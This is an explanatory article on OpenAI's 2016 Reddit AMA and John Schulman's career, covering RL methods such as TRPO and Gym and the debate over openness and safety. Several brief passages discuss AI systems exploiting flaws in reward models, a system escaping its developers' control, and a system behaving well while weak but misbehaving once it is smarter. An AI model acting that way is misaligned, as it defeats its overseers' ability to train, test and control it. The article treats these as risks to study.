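# John Schulman and the OpenAI research team's Reddit AMA of January 2016

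## What was the AMA, and what is known of Schulman's part in it?

On Saturday 9 January 2016, seven members of OpenAI, an artificial intelligence laboratory then four weeks old, answered questions from the public on r/MachineLearning, Reddit's machine learning forum. Reddit users call such a session an AMA, short for "ask me anything". Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of OpenAI* gives the date and forum. The technology news site Futurism published an edited selection of the exchanges and named the participants: Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer; Ilya Sutskever, the research director; and five research engineers and scientists, Andrej Karpathy, Durk Kingma, John Schulman, Vicki Cheung and Wojciech Zaremba.

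Schulman worked on reinforcement learning, the training of computer programs by trial and error, and later led the creation of ChatGPT. The known press coverage of the AMA records only that he was present. Futurism printed fourteen answers, none of them under his name.

### OpenAI in its first month

OpenAI had introduced itself on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit research company that would advance "digital intelligence" for the benefit of humanity as a whole, without needing to earn a financial return (OpenAI, 2015). The founders argued that nobody could predict when AI would reach human level, and that when it did, the world would need a leading research institution willing to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. Donors had committed $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. The donors included Brockman, the investors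 Sam Altman, Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, the entrepreneur Elon Musk, and Amazon's cloud computing business. Altman and Musk were co-chairs.

OpenAI's announcement said it would "strongly" encourage its researchers to publish their work as papers, blog posts or code, but did not guarantee that they would publish everything. It also said OpenAI would share any patents with the world. Fortune (2015) reported the same day that any advances would become publicly available, which went further than the announcement.

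One sentence of the announcement survives in two versions. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reprinted the text on launch day for the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with large-scale risks from technology. In that copy, OpenAI wants AI spread as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely", while OpenAI's own page now has only "as possible". It is unclear whether OpenAI edited its page later or circulated two versions at the time, but the difference matters to anyone citing the announcement as evidence of how much the founders thought about safety in 2015.

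The announcement named nine founding staff members. Seven of them, including both of the team's technical leaders, sat on the AMA panel four weeks later. The other two were Trevor Blackwell and Pamela Vagata.

### Schulman in January 2016

Schulman was finishing a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, under Pieter Abbeel, a professor who specialises in robot learning. In a 2023 interview with Kara Manke of UC Berkeley, he described studying physics at Caltech, coming to Berkeley for neuroscience, and spending his last trial placement in Abbeel's laboratory, where work on helicopter control and towel-folding robots interested him so much that he asked to change departments. The laboratory was interested in surgical stitching but had no surgical robot, so one of his early projects was teaching a wheeled, two-armed robot to tie knots.

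Schulman was dissatisfied with the robotics work because each demonstration took so much separate engineering that he doubted the methods would ever work for anything sophisticated in the real world. Meanwhile, deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data, had begun to give good results in computer vision. Schulman looked for a way to apply it to robotics and settled on reinforcement learning.

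Schulman told the podcast Manifold in 2019 that he had been considering existing research laboratories and start-ups, perhaps in robotics, when a group began to form around the idea of OpenAI. He knew some of its members through Berkeley friends and others through early meetings on AI safety, which he defined as making sure that AI systems do what people want and don't behave in unexpected and dangerous ways. For a while nobody was sure who else would join. He met Brockman and Sutskever early on, then Altman, and the plan became more definite after that. Zaremba, interviewed in *What could make AI conscious?*, remembered Schulman at a gathering in Napa around November 2015, where the group discussed what was still missing to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at practically everything. Schulman told Manke that this ambition was a reason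 he joined, because talking about AGI seemed crazy at the time and he wanted to work somewhere that accepted it.

The announcement lists Schulman's supervisor, Abbeel, as an adviser. According to OpenAI's *Welcome Pieter and Shivon*, Abbeel had been advising the founders since before the organisation existed. He joined full-time in April 2016.

Schulman stayed at OpenAI until August 2024 and from 2022 co-led the team that developed the models behind ChatGPT, according to Stanford HAI's biographical note *John Schulman*. He then moved to Anthropic, a rival developer. In February 2025 he left for Mira Murati's start-up, Thinking Machines Lab, and Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab* lists him as its chief scientist.

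### What the press coverage can support

Futurism's selection contains twelve questions and fourteen answers. Futurism attributes five of the answers to Sutskever, four to Brockman, two to Zaremba, and one each to Karpathy and Kingma. The remaining answer has no name above it.

The question was about what AI might be able to do in the near future. The writer expected speech recognition and machine translation between any two languages to be "fully solvable", and foresaw apps that estimate the calories in a plate of food or track every product in a supermarket. The writer said programs could already repaint a photograph in the style of Van Gogh, and that music would probably follow, with Chopin remixed as dubstep. Kingma then added a technical point under his own name.

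The unattributed answer's author is unknown. Schulman and Cheung are the only two panellists with no answer under their names in the selection, but three others have more than one, so somebody already quoted could have written this one too. The answer mentions robotics, Schulman's old field, but only as the last word in a list.

No answer is credited to Schulman, but Futurism's editors said they had picked some of the best questions and might have cut or reworded what they printed. He may have written a good deal that they left out, or he may have written nothing.

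Schulman's colleagues Brockman and Sutskever held the two senior technical posts, and they wrote about the organisation's plans mostly as "we". When they set out what OpenAI would work on, or what it would do if openness and safety came into conflict, they were publicly stating the position of a team that Schulman had helped to found and whose panel he had joined. Their answers are decent evidence of what OpenAI was prepared to tell outsiders in January 2016, but weak evidence of what Schulman privately thought, because a member of a group can accept its position while disagreeing with parts of it or caring about other things. Some of the other answers were personal. When asked what a vastly more powerful computer would let him do, Karpathy talked about his own networks and doubts.

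Schulman also gave some direct evidence that the founders had different motives. The hosts of Manifold suggested to him that OpenAI had begun as a reaction against DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. He replied that this had perhaps motivated at least one person in the original effort, whom he declined to name, but that it was not everyone's motive or the main one.

Brockman's answer about OpenAI's origins could easily mislead readers about how Schulman came to the organisation. On Reddit, Brockman traced OpenAI to a series of one-to-one conversations that turned into a plan over a dinner in Palo Alto in the summer of 2015. Timelines Wiki describes what looks like the same dinner, but places it in neighbouring Menlo Park and does not name Schulman among the guests. Schulman's own account, which includes the Berkeley friends and the safety meetings, does not mention a dinner. The two accounts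 are broadly compatible, but Brockman was describing his own path to OpenAI.

The usable sources for Schulman's opinions are therefore his own interviews and papers. These also have drawbacks, because he gave the interviews in 2019 and 2023, when later events may have affected his memory, and most of the papers have several authors.

### The terms behind the answers

The panel was writing for a forum of specialists and explained little. Most of the research discussion, and nearly all of Schulman's work from those years, uses a small set of technical terms.

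A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training changes these values step by step to bring the outputs closer to what the trainer wants. In supervised learning, every training example includes the right answer, such as the label "dog" for a photograph of a dog.

In reinforcement learning (RL), a program learns from rewards instead of being given right answers. *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016), which Schulman co-wrote and which appeared five months after the AMA, describes the usual framework. The program that learns, called the agent, acts in an environment, which is a world or simulation. At each step the agent takes an action, such as a robot's movement, a button press in a video game or a trade on a market. The environment then returns an observation and a number, called the reward. The steps continue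 until the episode ends, and the aim is to maximize the expected total reward per episode.

A standard exercise is to balance a pole hinged to a cart on a frictionless track. The agent can push the cart left or right. Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* lists the four numbers the agent observes: the cart's position, its speed, the pole's angle and how fast that angle is changing. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each step but is never told which push was right. The episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves too far from the centre, or, in the original version, after 200 steps. An agent that drops the pole at step 30 scores 30, and a perfect run in the original version scores 200.

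The agent's policy is the function that turns observations into actions, or into probabilities of actions. A person could write a simple policy by hand, such as "push towards the side the pole is leaning". In deep RL the policy is a neural network that takes in the four numbers and outputs, say, a 70 per cent chance of pushing right.

A value function estimates how much reward the agent can still expect from a given state if it keeps to its policy. An upright, nearly motionless pole has a high value early in the episode, while a pole at 11 degrees and falling fast has a value of a step or two. Suppose that in some state a push to the right leads on average to 50 more points and a push to the left to 30, and that the policy picks each half the time. The value of the state is then 40. The advantage of an action is the difference between what it brings and this average:

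advantage of pushing right = 50 − 40 = +10

advantage of pushing left = 30 − 40 = −10

A learning algorithm can use these figures to make the policy push right more often in that state. In practice, it has to estimate the figures from noisy experience, which is much of what makes RL difficult.

Exploration means trying unfamiliar actions in case they lead to larger rewards. It is hardly a problem with the cart, because every step earns a reward and even random pushes show the agent that some sequences last longer than others. But if the agent got only a single point, for keeping the pole up for all 200 steps, random pushing would almost never earn it, and the agent would have nothing to learn from. OpenAI's *Generative models*, a post from June 2016, called efficient exploration in large and continuous settings an unsolved challenge and described agents that thrash about until they stumble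 on a reward.

Unsupervised learning means finding structure in data that has neither labels nor rewards. One way to do this is to collect a large amount of data and train a network, called a generative model, to produce more of the same kind. The OpenAI post uses the example of 1.2 million photographs, which take up about 200 gigabytes once shrunk to a common size. One network of the period turned 100 random numbers into a small image, which was just noise before training. To improve the images, researchers can add a second network that classifies photographs as real or generated, then repeatedly adjust the first network so that its images are slightly harder to distinguish from real ones.

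The parameters of such a model might fill 100 megabytes, far too little to store the photographs, so the network can do well only by picking up regularities, such as the tendency of neighbouring pixels to share a colour. OpenAI's researchers thought that a machine trained this way might acquire some understanding of the world without anyone labelling it first. When Abbeel joined in April 2016, OpenAI announced that it would explore with him how to combine unsupervised learning with RL, Schulman's field. It believed that combining the two could address fundamental limitations of existing RL algorithms.

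## What did the team plan to research, and what did Schulman think RL needed?

In the answers that Futurism printed, Sutskever named three near-term research directions for the team: better ways to train generative models, "inferring algorithms from data", and new approaches to RL. The team would mostly do basic research, which he thought it did best. Plenty of people were already applying machine learning to practical problems, and OpenAI hoped to help them by making the systems more capable and easier to use.

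"Inferring algorithms from data" is probably the least familiar of these. A programmer writing code to add long numbers includes the rule for carrying a digit, but a system that infers the algorithm is given only sums and their answers, and has to find a procedure that still works when the numbers get longer.

Another user asked which open problem was the hardest. Sutskever answered "build AI", but said this was a poor problem because nobody could work on it directly. He picked unsupervised learning as a hard problem where he expected progress within a few years, because of recent advances in generative models. He also recommended work on supervised learning algorithms and on exploration in RL. Kingma also expected many advances in generative models, including fluent text-to-speech.

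These plans ruled out very little, since supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning together cover most of the field. A rival laboratory could have had the same plans. The list also may not have guided anyone's work much. In an interview he gave after joining Thinking Machines, summarized in TeamDay's *John Schulman: ChatGPT Could Have Been Built in 2018*, Schulman remembered early OpenAI as ragtag and rather like an academic group, with one to three people at a time following their own taste to work towards a paper or a blog post.

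A Reddit user asked whether AGI would follow within weeks if a genie upgraded a Titan X, a graphics card, to whatever might exist in 2050, 2100 or 3000. Karpathy replied that compute, data and algorithms all limited progress, and that most people thought mainly of compute. With a card from 2100, his networks would train faster and he could try more ideas, but he would still lack sufficiently elaborate data, benchmarks and environments. Even if thousands of robots collected data at once, he would be unsure what software to run on them or what objective to optimize. He concluded that "we're quite far".

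When another user asked about open datasets, Zaremba was less worried about a shortage. He thought ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had been very useful to computer vision partly because it also gave researchers a shared benchmark, a competition and workshops. He wrote that OpenAI would build a dataset if it identified one that would advance research, but that people could often do very good work with existing ones.

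### Why Schulman thought RL was hard

Schulman gave his own views on these questions in an interview in April 2016, more than three months after the AMA. The chipmaker NVIDIA published the interview, *Train Your Reinforcement Learning Agents at the OpenAI Gym*, on the day OpenAI launched Gym, a toolkit for RL research. He described OpenAI's daily work as research in unsupervised learning and RL, which fits Sutskever's answers.

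Asked how RL differs from other machine learning, Schulman said the difference lies in where the data comes from. A network learning to label photographs gets the same photographs however badly it does, but an RL agent's decisions determine which situations it meets next, and so what it can learn from. If an agent balancing a pole on a cart starts pushing left too often, the pole keeps falling to the right, so the agent experiences mostly short episodes and sees little successful balancing. Schulman said this dependence makes stable algorithms harder to develop and means the agent has to explore.

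In his doctoral thesis, *Optimizing Expectations*, Schulman (2016) identified noise as another difficulty. In supervised learning, a researcher can calculate exactly how the error depends on each parameter of the network. In RL, the workings of the environment are unknown, so the algorithm has to estimate from trial runs which changes would raise the reward. These estimates vary a great deal between batches of runs, which makes learning slow.

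Much of the noise comes from deciding which action deserves credit for a reward. Abbeel and Schulman explained in their 2016 tutorial, *Deep Reinforcement Learning through Policy Optimization*, that if an algorithm evaluates an action by everything that happens afterwards, the effects of later actions get mixed in. The signal-to-noise ratio is roughly inversely proportional to the number of steps, so it is about a tenth as high over 200 steps as over 20.

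A value function offers a shortcut. Suppose the pole-balancing agent is in a state with an estimated value of 40. It pushes right, earns 1 point and reaches a state with an estimated value of 49. The algorithm can estimate the advantage at once, without waiting for the end of the episode:

1 + 49 − 40 = +10

Relying on a value function is much less noisy, but if its estimates are wrong, the answer is wrong too. Schulman's technique, generalized advantage estimation, takes a weighted average of estimates that use the actual rewards from one step, two steps, three steps and so on before relying on the value function. He used it to get what were then the best results at teaching simulated three-dimensional robots to walk.

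Schulman had less to offer on exploration. His methods relied on the policy's own randomness to try new things, and he acknowledged in his thesis that such policies explore poorly in many problems and often end up with inferior solutions. Sutskever had also recommended exploration as an open problem in the January AMA.

### Gym and the trouble with comparing results

In OpenAI's announcement of Gym, Schulman and Brockman gave two reasons why RL research was slow. One was a shortage of good benchmarks. Large labelled datasets like ImageNet had driven progress in supervised learning, and the closest equivalent for RL would be a large and varied collection of environments. The existing collections lacked variety and were often hard to install. Karpathy had made much the same complaint on Reddit about AI in general.

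The other reason was that researchers used different environments. A small change in the reward function or the agent's allowed actions can make a task much easier or harder. Readers might therefore be unable to tell which algorithm was better, even when two papers reported scores on what looked like the same task.

Gym dealt with the first problem by putting many environments behind one interface. A program starts an episode with `reset`, which returns the first observation. It then sends each action with `step`, which returns the next observation, the reward, a flag showing whether the episode has ended, and some extra information. Because the commands are the same for every environment, a researcher can write a general algorithm once and try it on a cart, a video game or a simulated robot by changing little more than the environment's name. Brockman and colleagues standardised only the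 environment because they wanted people to be able to write both agents that learn after every step and agents that collect a batch of experience first.

The first release ranged from the cart and other small exercises to Atari games, simulated robots, and Go against a fixed computer opponent. It also included tasks such as adding long numbers and reversing sequences, which were small-scale examples of Sutskever's "inferring algorithms from data." These tasks are trivial for an ordinary program but difficult to learn purely from examples, and a researcher could make them harder by lengthening the sequence.

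To address the second problem, OpenAI gave every environment a version number and promised to raise it whenever the environment's behaviour changed. The original cart task, CartPole-v0, had a perfect score of 200. If OpenAI had doubled the episode length and kept the name, a score of 200 could have meant either a perfect run or half the maximum, depending on when the paper was written. Under the rule, the longer task would be named CartPole-v1, and 200 would remain the perfect score on CartPole-v0.

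Final scores alone don't allow a fair comparison, because a laboratory can raise its score by using more computing power. Brockman and colleagues therefore also wanted researchers to report how quickly an algorithm learned, for example how many episodes it took to reach 90 per cent of the best achievable score. Cheating was harder to prevent than in supervised learning, where organisers can hide the test answers from contestants. Gym's users trained and tested on the same public environments, so they could tune an algorithm to one task until it did well only there. OpenAI asked them to publish their code and a description of their method so that others could check their work, but this was a weaker safeguard than a hidden test because it depended on somebody choosing to check.

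Gym could help researchers find out which algorithm learned faster, but it did nothing in itself to make any of them more stable.

### Trust region policy optimization

Schulman was trying to make training stable with his main method at the time, trust region policy optimization (TRPO). Abbeel and Schulman explained that how far each update moves the policy matters so much in RL because the policy collects its own training data. An update that goes too far produces a bad policy, which then collects the next batch of data, and performance can collapse and never recover. In supervised learning, later updates will correct the mistake.

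TRPO works in rounds. The agent runs its current policy for a while, and the algorithm estimates the advantage of each action it took. The algorithm then looks for a new policy that makes this quantity as large as possible:

average of (new probability of the action ÷ old probability of the action) × advantage

It must do so while keeping the average KL divergence between the old and new policies below a limit that the researcher chooses.

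The ratio makes it possible to judge a new policy using data from the old one. If the new policy would choose an action 1.5 times as often, the action's advantage counts 1.5 times. But the estimate is reliable only for policies close to the old one, because a very different policy would take the agent into different states. KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, keeps the new policy close. For two actions the formula, with natural logarithms, is:

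KL = old₁ × ln(old₁ ÷ new₁) + old₂ × ln(old₂ ÷ new₂)

It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they move apart.

For example, a single state might have two possible actions. The old policy chooses the first with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.8. The actions' advantages are +2 and −0.5, and the limit on the divergence is 0.01.

| New probabilities | Ratios | Objective | KL divergence | Within the limit? |
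|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 and 0.80 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 0.25 and 0.75 | 1.25 and 0.9375 | 0.125 | about 0.007 | Yes |
| 0.30 and 0.70 | 1.5 and 0.875 | 0.25 | about 0.026 | No |

For the last row, the objective is 0.2 × 1.5 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.875 × (−0.5) = 0.6 − 0.35 = 0.25. That is the best score in the table, but the divergence is more than twice the limit, so TRPO rejects the move. In practice, the algorithm computes a promising direction and then tries shorter steps along it until one passes. Half the rejected step raises the first probability to 0.25, which is allowed. The highest allowed value is about 0.26.

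Without a limit, the objective would keep rising until the probability reached 1. The agent would stop taking the second action because of one batch of noisy estimates, and would then collect no more data about it.

TRPO came out of a mathematical guarantee. Abbeel and Schulman showed that the new policy's true performance is at least the objective minus a penalty, which is the largest KL divergence in any state multiplied by a constant. An algorithm that always improves this lower bound can never make the policy worse, apart from sampling error. The constant contains the factor 2γ ÷ (1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that shrinks each successive future reward. At γ = 0.99 the factor is 19,800, so keeping the guarantee would mean taking only tiny steps. TRPO replaces the penalty with a fixed limit and the largest divergence with the average. Schulman acknowledged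 in the thesis that these were practical approximations, so the algorithm people ran did not carry the guarantee. It still worked well in tests on simulated walking robots and on Atari games with only the screen image as input.

The tutorial also described a simpler variant called "proximal" policy optimization. It subtracts a penalty for divergence, which it raises after each round if the policy moved too far and lowers if the policy moved too little. Abbeel and Schulman reported that it performed about as well as TRPO, with easier mathematics.

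### What became of the 2016 priorities

OpenAI soon tried to take the idea of many environments much further with Universe, a project to collect large numbers of video games and web-browsing tasks for agents to learn from. Universe was among the failed projects Schulman discussed in the Thinking Machines-era interview, according to daily.dev's summary. TeamDay reports that he thought the idea was deeply right but about a decade early.

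Schulman gave more detail about a related project, World of Bits, on the podcast TalkRL. OpenAI had wanted agents to carry out instructions on the web, such as finding the address of a building, by looking at the pixels on the screen. It was "way too early", and the team dropped it for a few years. When Schulman and his colleagues returned to the idea with WebGPT in 2021, they used a language model that already read and wrote well, and let it search, scroll and click through web pages as text. This approach worked. The earlier agents had lacked knowledge they could apply to the task, and training on more tasks could not make up for that. Karpathy was more critical of this period. Web Directions' *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, a summary of a later interview, reports that he considered the heavy focus on RL in games like Atari a "misstep", because the networks were not powerful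 enough to represent the world.

The knowledge came from generative models, the first item on Sutskever's list. A language model is a generative model of text that learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from the ones before. So the list was right, but the team does not seem to have foreseen how. None of the research plans that Futurism printed mentions language models. Schulman recalled in 2026 that people at early OpenAI had doubted that prediction alone would lead to intelligence. They thought that the interesting parts of a text account for so little of the prediction error that noise would drown them out, and that researchers would have to design a better objective, but prediction worked without one. His recollection appears in a partial Chinese translation of a podcast discussion by 张, in *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from recursive self-improvement?").

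RL later took on a role that neither Gym nor the AMA answers had described, which was training language models to be useful. Schulman told TalkRL that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had amazed him, and that he saw making such models useful as the next frontier. He was still interested in RL, but benchmarks had left out the basic question of where the reward comes from. Somebody can write a reward function in code for a simulated environment, but nobody can write one for a helpful answer, so people have to judge what the model did. Karpathy had raised a similar problem in January 2016 when he admitted that he wouldn't know what objective to give his thousands of robots.

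The resulting method, RL from human feedback, starts with people demonstrating the task and a model learning to imitate them. People then compare pairs of the model's answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give better answers higher scores. RL trains the first model to produce answers that score well. The model soon starts to exploit flaws in the reward model, so the researchers collect new comparisons, retrain the reward model and run RL again. Schulman worried less about random disagreement between the raters than about biases they shared. For instance, they often preferred longer answers, so a careless team could train a model to be long-winded.

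Schulman's work on stability carried over to language models. TalkRL's host introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm Schulman is best known for, as a descendant of TRPO. PPO clips the ratio of new to old probabilities to limit it. Backlist, summarising a post by Schulman, reports that the ratio and the clipping help with language models for reasons not anticipated in the original paper, such as small numerical errors. Manke describes the team Schulman led on ChatGPT as OpenAI's reinforcement learning team, so new approaches to RL are the priority that most clearly links his own 2016 research to a product.

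Exploration was difficult in 2016 because an agent had to stumble on its first reward by luck. Beren Millidge, who took part in the 2026 discussion with Schulman, said that training on large amounts of synthetic reasoning now brings a model about 80 per cent of the way to its final state before RL begins. An agent that starts there seldom needs such luck. According to 张, Schulman said that after RL, models keep returning to the same story themes and character names. A policy that has narrowed like this has also stopped trying many of the alternatives, so exploration may now be a problem late in training rather than at the start.

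Value functions, which were central to Schulman's thesis, have since gone out of fashion in RL, according to daily.dev. Schulman expects them to return as models take on longer tasks. His 2016 argument about noise supports this, because judging an action by everything that follows gets harder with every extra step.

It is less clear whether Schulman was right about robots. When NVIDIA asked whether more realistic graphics would help robots transfer what they learned to the real world, he said he believed photorealistic rendering was already good enough for policies trained in simulation to do so. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder still treats RL in simulation as something robotics needs to add to its training methods, and would first have robots learn by imitation on a large scale. If Vedder is right, Schulman identified one part of the method but left out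 the imitation learning that comes before it.

By 2024 Schulman was looking to RL to train models for longer tasks, such as whole coding projects. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, that this training might go quite far, but he expected other deficits to remain, perhaps in taste or handling ambiguity. Patel (2026) asked him that September, in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, what technical obstacle could explain a world without superintelligence in 2036. Schulman answered that models might keep holding research back where their judgment was worse than people's or where they could not check their own work well enough. He said each new model amazes people, then starts to feel dumb after a month or so, and nobody can tell how many more times this will happen.

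He was explaining how progress might disappoint because Patel had asked him to, but he expected much faster progress himself. According to 张, he thought AI would surpass the best human experts in three to four years at all the intellectual work people can do on a computer.

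## What did the team promise about openness and safety, and where has Schulman stood since?

One Reddit user raised the possibility that AI could become very dangerous within one to three decades, through misuse or accidents, and that too much openness from OpenAI might then prove to be a mistake. The user asked the panel how well OpenAI's culture would recognise signs of danger, and what OpenAI would do if openness and safety conflicted.

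Brockman replied, as Futurism printed it, that OpenAI considered only its founding mission of benefiting humanity as a whole immutable, and everything else a tactic. For now the best tactic was to be "quite open", which meant publishing, releasing code, and working with universities and companies to put AI to use. OpenAI might write proprietary code for a company if an important collaboration required it, but only as a very rare exception and only for exceptional benefit outside that company. It would keep changing its tactics and would be transparent about the changes unless that seemed unsafe. In an irreconcilable conflict, it would put safety first.

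That is a clear order of priorities, but Brockman didn't explain who would decide that a conflict was irreconcilable, or on what evidence. He also skipped the part about recognising danger. His exception for unsafe disclosures makes the promise of transparency hard to check, because outsiders can't easily tell whether a laboratory is withholding information for safety or commercial reasons.

Another user asked whether OpenAI would have an ethics committee or rely on its researchers' judgment. Sutskever answered that it would build a committee, starting with a "seed committee" of Musk and Altman. They were OpenAI's co-chairs, so at first the committee would not be independent of the leadership. Sutskever thought how the founders had set up the organisation mattered more. Its current strategy was to publish papers and code, but if it discovered something that made malicious systems easy to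 build, it would be "extremely thoughtful" about how to distribute the result. The "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from the fruits of AI as much as possible, a definition that would allow a laboratory to keep all its code secret.

Sutskever also acknowledged that somebody would have to solve the AI control problem, which is how to make a very capable system do what people intend, at some point on the way to building such systems. His example was a capable robot whose reward function is a large neural network. He said nobody could build such a robot yet. In the pole-balancing exercise, the reward is one point per step, a rule anyone can read, but a network's rule is spread across a huge number of parameters. Nobody can list in advance the situations it would score highly, so it may be hard to predict what the robot will do. The reward model used to train ChatGPT was also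 a neural network, and the trouble Schulman's team had with its flaws was a mild form of the same problem.

A user pointed out that companies might give OpenAI data it couldn't publish, and asked how the research could then stay open. Zaremba said OpenAI would do most of its research on public datasets. If it came to rely on proprietary data, it would try to persuade the owner to release an anonymised version, or else use less of the data.

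### The email of 2 January

A week before the AMA, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, sent Musk an email criticising OpenAI. He had noticed Musk, Altman and others praising open-source AI in interviews, and warned that openness would not solve the safety problem and might make the world more dangerous. He linked to Scott Alexander's essay *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), from the blog Slate Star Codex, and asked for counter-arguments. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reprints the exchange, which later became a document in the court case Musk v. Altman.

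Musk forwarded the message, and Sutskever replied to him, Altman and Brockman without arguing against the essay. He summarised its worry as a "hard takeoff", a sudden leap in AI's abilities. If one occurred, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, he wrote, open-sourcing everything would help an unscrupulous person with overwhelming amounts of hardware to build the unsafe kind. It would make sense, he said, to become less open as AI got closer. Everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, but it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup".

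Sutskever and Brockman were on the Reddit panel seven days later and told the public that openness was conditional. Sutskever defined "Open" almost exactly as he had in the email. They were more careful about this than Altman, who had told the journalist Steven Levy in December that "anything the group develops will be available to everyone".

However, they didn't disclose how open they expected OpenAI to become. On Reddit, Sutskever, the research director, described holding back as a response to a possible dangerous discovery. In private, he expected OpenAI to routinely share less as it got closer to its goal. Brockman had just received this prediction when he told Reddit that it was very hard to predict what would bring the most benefit in future.

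Neither of them mentioned recruitment either. Researchers generally like to publish, so a new laboratory competing with Google for staff had an obvious reason to let them. That isn't shameful, and a one-line aside in an email doesn't prove it was the only motive. But the AMA took place on a forum full of potential recruits, and Futurism introduced its selection by noting that OpenAI was hiring. Someone considering a job there because of its openness would have wanted to know that its research director expected the openness to decline.

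Schulman was not a recipient of the email, and nothing in the exchange indicates whether he knew of it.

### Was publication dangerous?

Levy had already asked the founders whether OpenAI would be empowering a "Dr. Evil". Musk said they had debated the question quite a bit. Altman argued that society copes with bad people because most people are good and can act together, and that many AIs could restrain the occasional bad actor in the same way. He said nothing could counteract a single AI vastly more powerful than everything else if it malfunctioned or fell into the wrong hands.

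Alexander objected that this assumes somebody will control the AI. He replaced Dr. Evil with Dr. Good, who knows that a badly designed AI could escape control and will test for as long as it takes, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. Suppose Dr. Good has a working design and needs two years to test it. If the design is secret and Dr. Amoral is three years behind, Dr. Good has time to finish. If Dr. Good publishes it, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on that day, so the most careless developer in the world determines how long the AI is tested before it is used.

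How much this matters depends on how fast AI improves. If it takes twenty years to get from animal-level to superhuman ability, a laboratory with a six-month lead is only slightly ahead, its rivals can respond, and Altman's picture of many AIs balancing one another is plausible. If it takes a month, there is no period when many people have AIs of similar strength. Alexander thought such a fast transition, or hard takeoff, was a serious possibility because something like it had happened before. Evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, and hominids then got from spears to nuclear weapons in a few tens of thousands of years. A fast transition would also undermine safety testing, because a system that behaves well when it is as intelligent as a cow may misbehave once it is smarter than its makers.

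He thought the benefits of openness were too small to justify the risk, since software is easy to copy, Microsoft's dominance had not lasted, and governments can break up monopolies. Only an AI able to overpower a government before anyone reacted would escape these limits, and that again requires a fast takeoff. He added that if such an AI stayed obedient, Dr. Evil would become a real concern, and OpenAI shouldn't be giving him its research.

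The argument is strong if a fast takeoff is likely and much weaker if it isn't. Alexander also passed quickly over the hardware requirement in Sutskever's summary. A published method is dangerous only in the hands of someone who can afford to run it, so the careless developer is more likely to be a rival company or a state than a lone amateur. Alexander ended by hoping that OpenAI's leaders had a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly. On Reddit, Brockman and Sutskever said they were willing to hold things back but described no such process.

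In August, Krakovna (2016) noted in *Clopen AI* that people who worried about AI safety disagreed about openness. Hibbard (2016) answered Alexander directly in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*. He wanted the public to overwhelmingly support transparency and oppose secret, large-scale AI projects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished kinds of openness that the Reddit answers had not separated. In an abstract quoted in O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2016), he judged openness about safety measures and goals plausibly good, but said openness about source code and science could intensify competition just as advanced AI arrived, until no developer could both win the race and take safety precautions.

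A year later, Hoffman argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that OpenAI would do harm simply by existing. While DeepMind had a comfortable lead, it could stop to check anything that looked dangerous without falling behind. With a credible competitor close behind, it might lose the lead by stopping, and each side might cut corners because it trusted itself more than the other. Publishing results would then help create more competitors. If OpenAI's research turned out to have little to do with superintelligence, Hoffman thought it would still draw money and talent away from groups working on long-term safety.

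Readers made some good objections in the comments under his post. Facebook, Google Brain, Microsoft and Baidu all had serious research groups before OpenAI existed, so the race wasn't just between two groups. One reader thought that DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, had done far more to provoke competition in Asia. Another pointed out that Sutskever and Brockman had both said they wouldn't release dangerous work. Hoffman called this "strategic ambiguity" and suggested distrusting promises that contradicted each other. These objections make it hard to blame the race on OpenAI, but they don't refute the narrower claim that publishing helps whoever is behind.

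Hoffman acknowledged that many people at OpenAI cared about safety and had done real work on it. His example was the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Schulman co-wrote. But Hoffman couldn't see how this work made sense in the same organisation as research to make AI more capable.

### Schulman's statements at OpenAI

When NVIDIA asked Schulman about OpenAI's mission in April 2016, he said it was to advance AI in the ways that would "maximally benefit humanity as a whole". His answer resembles the founding announcement and Brockman's answer on Reddit. Schulman did not include openness in the mission, which fits Brockman's view that openness was only a tactic, but a one-sentence reply in an interview about a software release is weak evidence.

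Schulman said newcomers could download the code that Gym's users shared, check that it worked and tinker with it. He called this checking "an important and useful service". His reason for openness was that it helps people find out which results are true, which applies whether or not AI ever becomes dangerous.

Schulman next discussed OpenAI's goals in public on 8 August 2019, in *Manifold Episode #16* (Hsu, 2019). Co-host Steve Hsu's list of topics included OpenAI's creation and aims, runaway self-improvement in AI, and drones that kill people. The episode also covered GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had at first declined to release in full because it feared misuse. Schulman's remarks about safety meetings and DeepMind concern why people founded OpenAI, and don't make clear what he thought it should publish.

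Schulman's name is on a much firmer statement from March 2024. Musk had sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman the week before. *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans* (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024) reports his allegation that the organisation had abandoned open-source technology meant to benefit humanity and had in effect become a closed subsidiary of Microsoft. OpenAI (2024) replied with a post that listed Brockman, Sutskever, Schulman, Altman and Zaremba as authors alongside the company. Four of the five had been on the AMA panel.

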